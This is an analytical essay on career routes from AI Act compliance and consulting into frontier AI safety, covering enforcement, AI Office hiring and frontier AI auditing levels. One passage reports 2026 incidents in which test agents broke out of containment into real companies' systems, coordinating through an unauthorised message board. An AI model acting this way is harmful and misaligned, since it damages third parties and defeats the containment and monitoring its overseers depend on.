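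This evidence is much stronger than that from the other studies, because plants were assigned to the new system at random. But the four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Smoke is easier to measure than the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, and a second team can repeat a smoke reading more easily than it can check a judgement about that risk.

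The results are still a reason to doubt that someone can do good at a Big Four firm by being more honest than other consultants. Pay and supervision changed the behaviour of people already in the job, whereas an unusually strict auditor under the old system could presumably have lost the client. The comparison is closest for assurance work. Much AI Act consulting is advice, which nobody presents as an independent check.

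### Profit pressure at frontier companies

Frontier companies have the most relevant duties, but they may also have the strongest reasons to get around them. *Corporate AI Labs’ Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), an essay on Dominik Hermle's Substack, argues that staying at the frontier takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and major investors can fund it. These backers expect profits and can take their money elsewhere, so a company that holds back a valuable model for safety reasons may lose the funding it needs to compete. Its safety framework, a published policy on testing and safeguards, can't protect against this pressure if management is free to rewrite it.

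The essay's main example is OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days, after Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered to hire him and the staff. The board had the formal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out, which suggests that a compliance officer would struggle to enforce decisions too.

The argument has limits, some of which the essay acknowledges. Customers want reliable products, so safety is often profitable. Also, when the essay was written in July 2024, no outside body could enforce these frameworks, whereas the AI Office can now impose penalties that investors care about. The profit motive might therefore help a compliance officer if the company expects the penalty to exceed the gain from releasing early.

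This year's accidents tested the frameworks. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that some 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 took part in the attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini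 hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both had published frameworks, but these did not prevent the break-ins. That counts against relying on documents, but it isn't clear evidence that the companies put profit ahead of governance. The public accounts describe bad containment and poor monitoring, not an executive overruling a risk officer to meet a launch date. Commercial pressure to move quickly may have contributed to both, but the accounts don't establish that. Anthropic also disclosed its own cases, which a company that cared only about appearances might have avoided doing.

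The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority.

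The exemption is in Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A cybersecurity evaluation of an unreleased model seems to qualify. However, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and these agents reached real companies' systems. The drafters probably had planned trials in mind, so it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would be odd if the Act did not apply before release. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office will have little power over companies while their most capable models are unreleased, and the companies' compliance staff will find it harder to insist on safer tests.

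### How much power a compliance job has

Enforcement seems to matter most. New York's law required independent auditors, but companies were unlikely to be punished for ignoring it. In Gujarat, honest reports led to lower emissions because the regulator was willing to punish the worst plants. Auditor independence matters too, since the same regulator had received false reports for years while plants paid their auditors directly. The evidence that authority to stop a release matters is weaker and rests mainly on the bank study, but a compliance officer without that authority can only try to persuade the people who have it.

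A compliance officer at a typical bank or insurer has little power today to change what the company does. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, and the AI Act does not give the officer even the formal independence of a data protection officer. Once the duties apply, the officer will have one real source of power, because a new high-risk system that fails its conformity assessment cannot legally be launched. But where the company does the assessment itself, a senior manager can overrule the officer on whether the system passes.

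Consultants have even less power, because the client chooses and pays their firm and decides what to do with their advice. They may see problems at many companies, but they can't stop a launch at any of them.

The risk executive at a frontier company comes closest to having all three. The regulator can already act, and the Code encourages companies to keep this post separate from research and product development, but the company decides whether the executive can halt a release. Junior staff depend on the executive's authority, so an applicant for such a team has good reason to ask whom it reports to, when it last delayed a release, and who had the final say.

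## Whether the skills and people reach frontier AI safety

A compliance officer at a bank who wants to work on catastrophic risk will almost certainly have to change employers. How hard that is depends on where they apply. A lawyer with two years of AI Act work fits one of the AI Office's latest job profiles almost exactly, while most governance jobs at Google DeepMind call for experience that a bank can't provide.

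### What the vacancies ask for

The AI Office expects to hire about 40 people in 2027 to enforce the AI Act, if its budget allows, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Most will join either the AI safety unit, which supervises the most capable models, or the unit for regulation and compliance. The Commission matches candidates to units, so a new hire could be assigned to parts of the Act that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

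Legal officers need a master's degree in law and two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, or a bachelor's degree and three years' experience. The experience must include hands-on compliance monitoring, assessments, audits or investigations, either at a public authority or while advising or representing regulated companies. Knowledge of the high-risk sectors is an advantage.

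The office is also looking for technology specialists. One sub-profile is for people who audit AI systems and models against regulatory requirements, find the gaps and plan how to close them. This work is close to what the Big Four sell. The other sub-profiles call for expertise that compliance work rarely teaches, in areas such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, loss of control and biological weapons.

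Google DeepMind wants a different background for its governance manager. *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind* requires at least seven years in public policy, national security or the AI industry, and at least three years' work on frontier AI safety and governance. The company would also prefer someone with a trusted network of AI safety contacts that includes senior government officials.

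A DeepMind (2026) vacancy in London for an "emerging impacts manager" is more accessible. It requires five years of work in AI ethics and safety, which can include legal or governance roles, and experience leading full assessments of a technology's ethical and social effects. A Google DeepMind research post in risk modelling and governance is much harder to qualify for, requiring at least a PhD or equivalent experience and three years of frontier safety or governance research.

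| Vacancy | Bank compliance officer | Big Four consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Legal officer, AI Office | Qualifies with a law degree and two or three years of relevant work | Same, and advising companies explicitly counts |
| Audit and compliance specialist, AI Office | Knows the method but has probably never audited a general-purpose model | Probably the closest match, if technically trained |
| AI safety specialist, AI Office | Lacks model evaluation and red-teaming | Usually lacks the same |
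| Governance manager, Google DeepMind | Lacks the three years on frontier AI and the network | Same, unless a client was a frontier developer |
| Emerging impacts manager, DeepMind | Possible after five years, if the work counts as AI ethics and safety | Possible on the same condition |
| Risk modelling researcher, Google DeepMind | Lacks the research record | Lacks the research record |

To meet DeepMind's minimum of three years on frontier AI, a bank compliance officer would first need another frontier job. The AI Office could provide one, since it accepts ordinary regulatory experience, and a few years in its safety unit would presumably count towards the minimum. Job advertisements are an imperfect guide, because employers sometimes hire people who don't meet every requirement, and advertisements don't show how many others applied.

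### Why the AI Office struggles to hire

The AI Office is short of staff, which may help applicants. It had more than 140 employees earlier this year, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Eight think tanks want 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). In September, The New York Times found that staff and funding limits had hampered enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

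The causes of the AI Office's hiring struggles mostly concern technical experts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reported that recent advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn over $1 million. Recruitment took months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Europe has few suitable experts, and many of them prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

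Senior posts have been especially hard to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from the AI Office's creation in June 2024 until Matthieu Delescluse's appointment in December 2025, when the office still lacked a lead scientific adviser (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

A compliance lawyer would face some of these obstacles but not all. Pay would be less of an obstacle, since the IAPP's figure for European base salaries was $112,000. The hiring process is slow for everyone, and applicants to the latest call go into a database that the Commission consults when a post comes up. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six years, which may put off someone with a permanent job.

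But a shortage of machine learning experts doesn't mean a shortage of lawyers. The senior professional who was trying to enter AI safety had not found it easy, even though people in the field complain about a lack of talent. The AI Office may well have plenty of applicants who can interpret Article 55 while having too few people who can test a model.

### Auditing as a bridge

Auditing combines both kinds of work, so it is probably the likeliest way across. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts with access to confidential information check whether a frontier company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far others can rely on an audit:

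- **AAL-1** takes a few weeks and covers one system. The auditors test the system from outside, see a limited amount of confidential material, and largely take the company's word for the rest.
- **AAL-2** takes months and also covers the company's wider practices. The auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, read internal records and interview staff. They can detect carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud.
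- **AAL-3** runs for years, with full access to the models and the right to examine anything. It should detect most concealment.
- **AAL-4** assumes that the company may be actively deceiving its auditors. It adds tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams, and is meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival states.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the top two levels cost several million dollars a year. In January they considered only AAL-1 achievable straight away. They recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

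People from compliance would have the most to offer at AAL-2. Part of an AAL-2 audit is comparing how a company decided to release a model with how its policy requires it to decide. This involves reading release checklists and escalation logs, interviewing people in several departments, and noticing when an approval is missing. A good bank auditor already does this kind of work. But the audit also includes rerunning dangerous-capability tests, which a bank auditor can't do, so the two parts would need different people.

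Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of mixed team. They list accounting and law firms among the possible providers and suggest that large professional services firms form partnerships with specialist AI testers. They worry about the supply of auditors, partly because there are few technical experts and many of them own shares in the companies they would audit. Among other remedies, they propose an accreditation programme with a basic tier in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, followed by specialist certificates. However, they call academic researchers particularly promising recruits because researchers already have many of the technical skills, which suggests that compliance experience isn't the scarcest qualification.

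Frontier companies could also hire their own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible work by what the auditors examine. Audits of the model need scarce AI safety specialists. Ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. Audits of governance, such as who can approve a release and what gets reported to the board, can use established methods and need few technical tools.

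This is the best evidence that some compliance skills are useful at a frontier company, though it is the judgement of people who design such functions, not a study of auditors who changed fields. Gomez and colleagues also warn about governance audits. Before its 2017 data breach, the American credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it left known security flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the policies could have missed the problem.

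The company could organise internal audit in several ways. An in-house team knows the company well and keeps sensitive information inside it, but outsiders may doubt the team's independence. Outsourcing is quick to set up and brings in skilled auditors, but they may understand less about the technology, and the company has to share sensitive information with them. In a co-sourced arrangement, an internal chief audit executive stays in charge and brings in specialists for particular reviews. Gomez and colleagues think this arrangement gives frontier companies the most flexibility.

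A consultant might start with outsourced work for a frontier company and later join its staff. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outside firms, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A frontier company could do the same, but there are very few such companies. If each of the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's chairs had in mind employed 20 internal auditors, a number chosen only for illustration, there would be 100 to 300 such jobs, probably far fewer than in compliance for high-risk systems.

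New laws could increase demand. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three nonprofits and a group of politicians and researchers wrote to EU leaders about enforcement. They said the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

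It is uncertain how much of this work the Big Four could do. They have the methods, the staff and the experience of reporting to boards. But they would need to hire or borrow people who can draw out a model's capabilities, and those people can earn far more at an AI company. The firms would also have to choose between advising a frontier company and auditing it, since Brundage and colleagues want the two kept strictly separate. A consultant who joins a Big Four firm hoping to audit frontier models should ask whether it has any clients for such audits, and whether the AI Act team or the cybersecurity team would do the work.

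### People who have made the move

Some people have moved from this kind of work to catastrophic risk. Kathrin Gardhouse, for example, worked in data protection and AI governance consulting and was an external data protection officer at AI startups, according to a University of Toronto staff profile. Gardhouse now advises policymakers on catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI at The Future Society, one of the nonprofits behind the letter to EU leaders.

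Gardhouse's consulting may not have been decisive. Gardhouse also has a philosophy PhD and legal training in Germany and Ontario, and spent the summer of 2025 as a fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, writing about the AI Office's enforcement powers. The fellowship looks like more direct preparation than the consulting, although experience with regulated companies may have made that subject easier to write about.

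Some compliance professionals gain influence without leaving their company. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected Catarina Santos Nunes as one of its two co-chairs in November. Santos Nunes is chief operating and compliance officer at Starkdata, a Portuguese AI analytics company. The AI Office briefed the forum on enforcement, AI incidents and the automation of AI research, so at least one person with a compliance job can take part in those discussions. But Santos Nunes also helps run the company, and few compliance officers are that senior.

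The best-known recruits to the AI Office's safety unit came from outside corporate compliance. Transformer names Jan Brauner from Oxford University and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Delescluse, the unit's head, had spent two decades in digital policy. Reporters tend to write about managers and prominent technical experts, so the other staff could still include someone like a former bank lawyer.

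These few cases don't show how often people who try to move from compliance to frontier AI safety succeed. Estimating that would require knowing how many tried and how many got a job, and it would help to know how similar people who never worked in compliance did. Placement figures from transition programmes would only partly solve the problem, because the programmes choose applicants who already look likely to succeed. The programmes may still be worth joining. Talos Network's programme for mid-career professionals starts with an online bootcamp that participants can attend without leaving a full-time job, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board.

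### Two routes with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers can show what the choice of route depends on, but we would need a real success rate to know which route is better. Suppose a year in a frontier job reduces risk by 100 units and a year in ordinary compliance reduces it by 1.

On Route A, a person works in compliance for three years and then has a 10 percent chance of getting a frontier job. If they don't get one, they stay in compliance. On Route B, they spend a year on unpaid preparation, worth 0, and then have a 5 percent chance of getting a frontier job. If they don't get one, they take a compliance job and never try again.

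Over ten years, the expected totals are:

- Route A: 3 × 1 + 7 × (0.10 × 100 + 0.90 × 1) = 3 + 7 × 10.9 = 79.3
- Route B: 1 × 0 + 9 × (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) = 9 × 5.95 = 53.6

Over four years, the order reverses:

- Route A: 3 × 1 + 1 × 10.9 = 13.9
- Route B: 1 × 0 + 3 × 5.95 = 17.9

Route A offers twice the chance of a frontier job, but the person can't start one until the fourth year. That leaves seven years of better odds over a ten-year period, but only one over a four-year period. The two routes are equal over about 4.8 years. Someone who thinks the next four years will determine how dangerous AI becomes has much less reason to spend three of them at a bank.

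The ten-year result is also sensitive to the least certain number, the 10 percent chance that three years of compliance work leads to a frontier job. Nobody has the data to tell whether that chance is 10 percent or 6 percent, and at 6 percent Route B would come out slightly ahead.

Counting only counterfactual impact lowers every total but doesn't necessarily change their order. If the next candidate for every job would do 90 percent as well, each total falls to a tenth, and Route A still has the higher ten-year total, 7.9 to 5.4. The order can change if one route leads to a job that is harder to fill. Suppose Route A leads to a legal post with many good applicants, where the person adds 10 units a year, and Route B leads to a technical post with few, where they add 20. With compliance still worth 0.1, Route B then has the higher total, 9.9 to 7.9. If a post would otherwise stay empty, as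 the top job in the AI Office's safety unit did for a year and a half, nearly all the value of the person's work there is counterfactual.

The most important assumption may be that people on Route B never try again. If they could fall back on a compliance job and get Route A's 10 percent chance three years later, their ten-year total would be 0.05 × 900 + 0.95 × (3 + 6 × 10.9), or about 110, well above the total for either original route. Few people can afford an unpaid year, but many could apply to the AI Office or an evaluator before accepting a compliance job, and keep applying after they start it.
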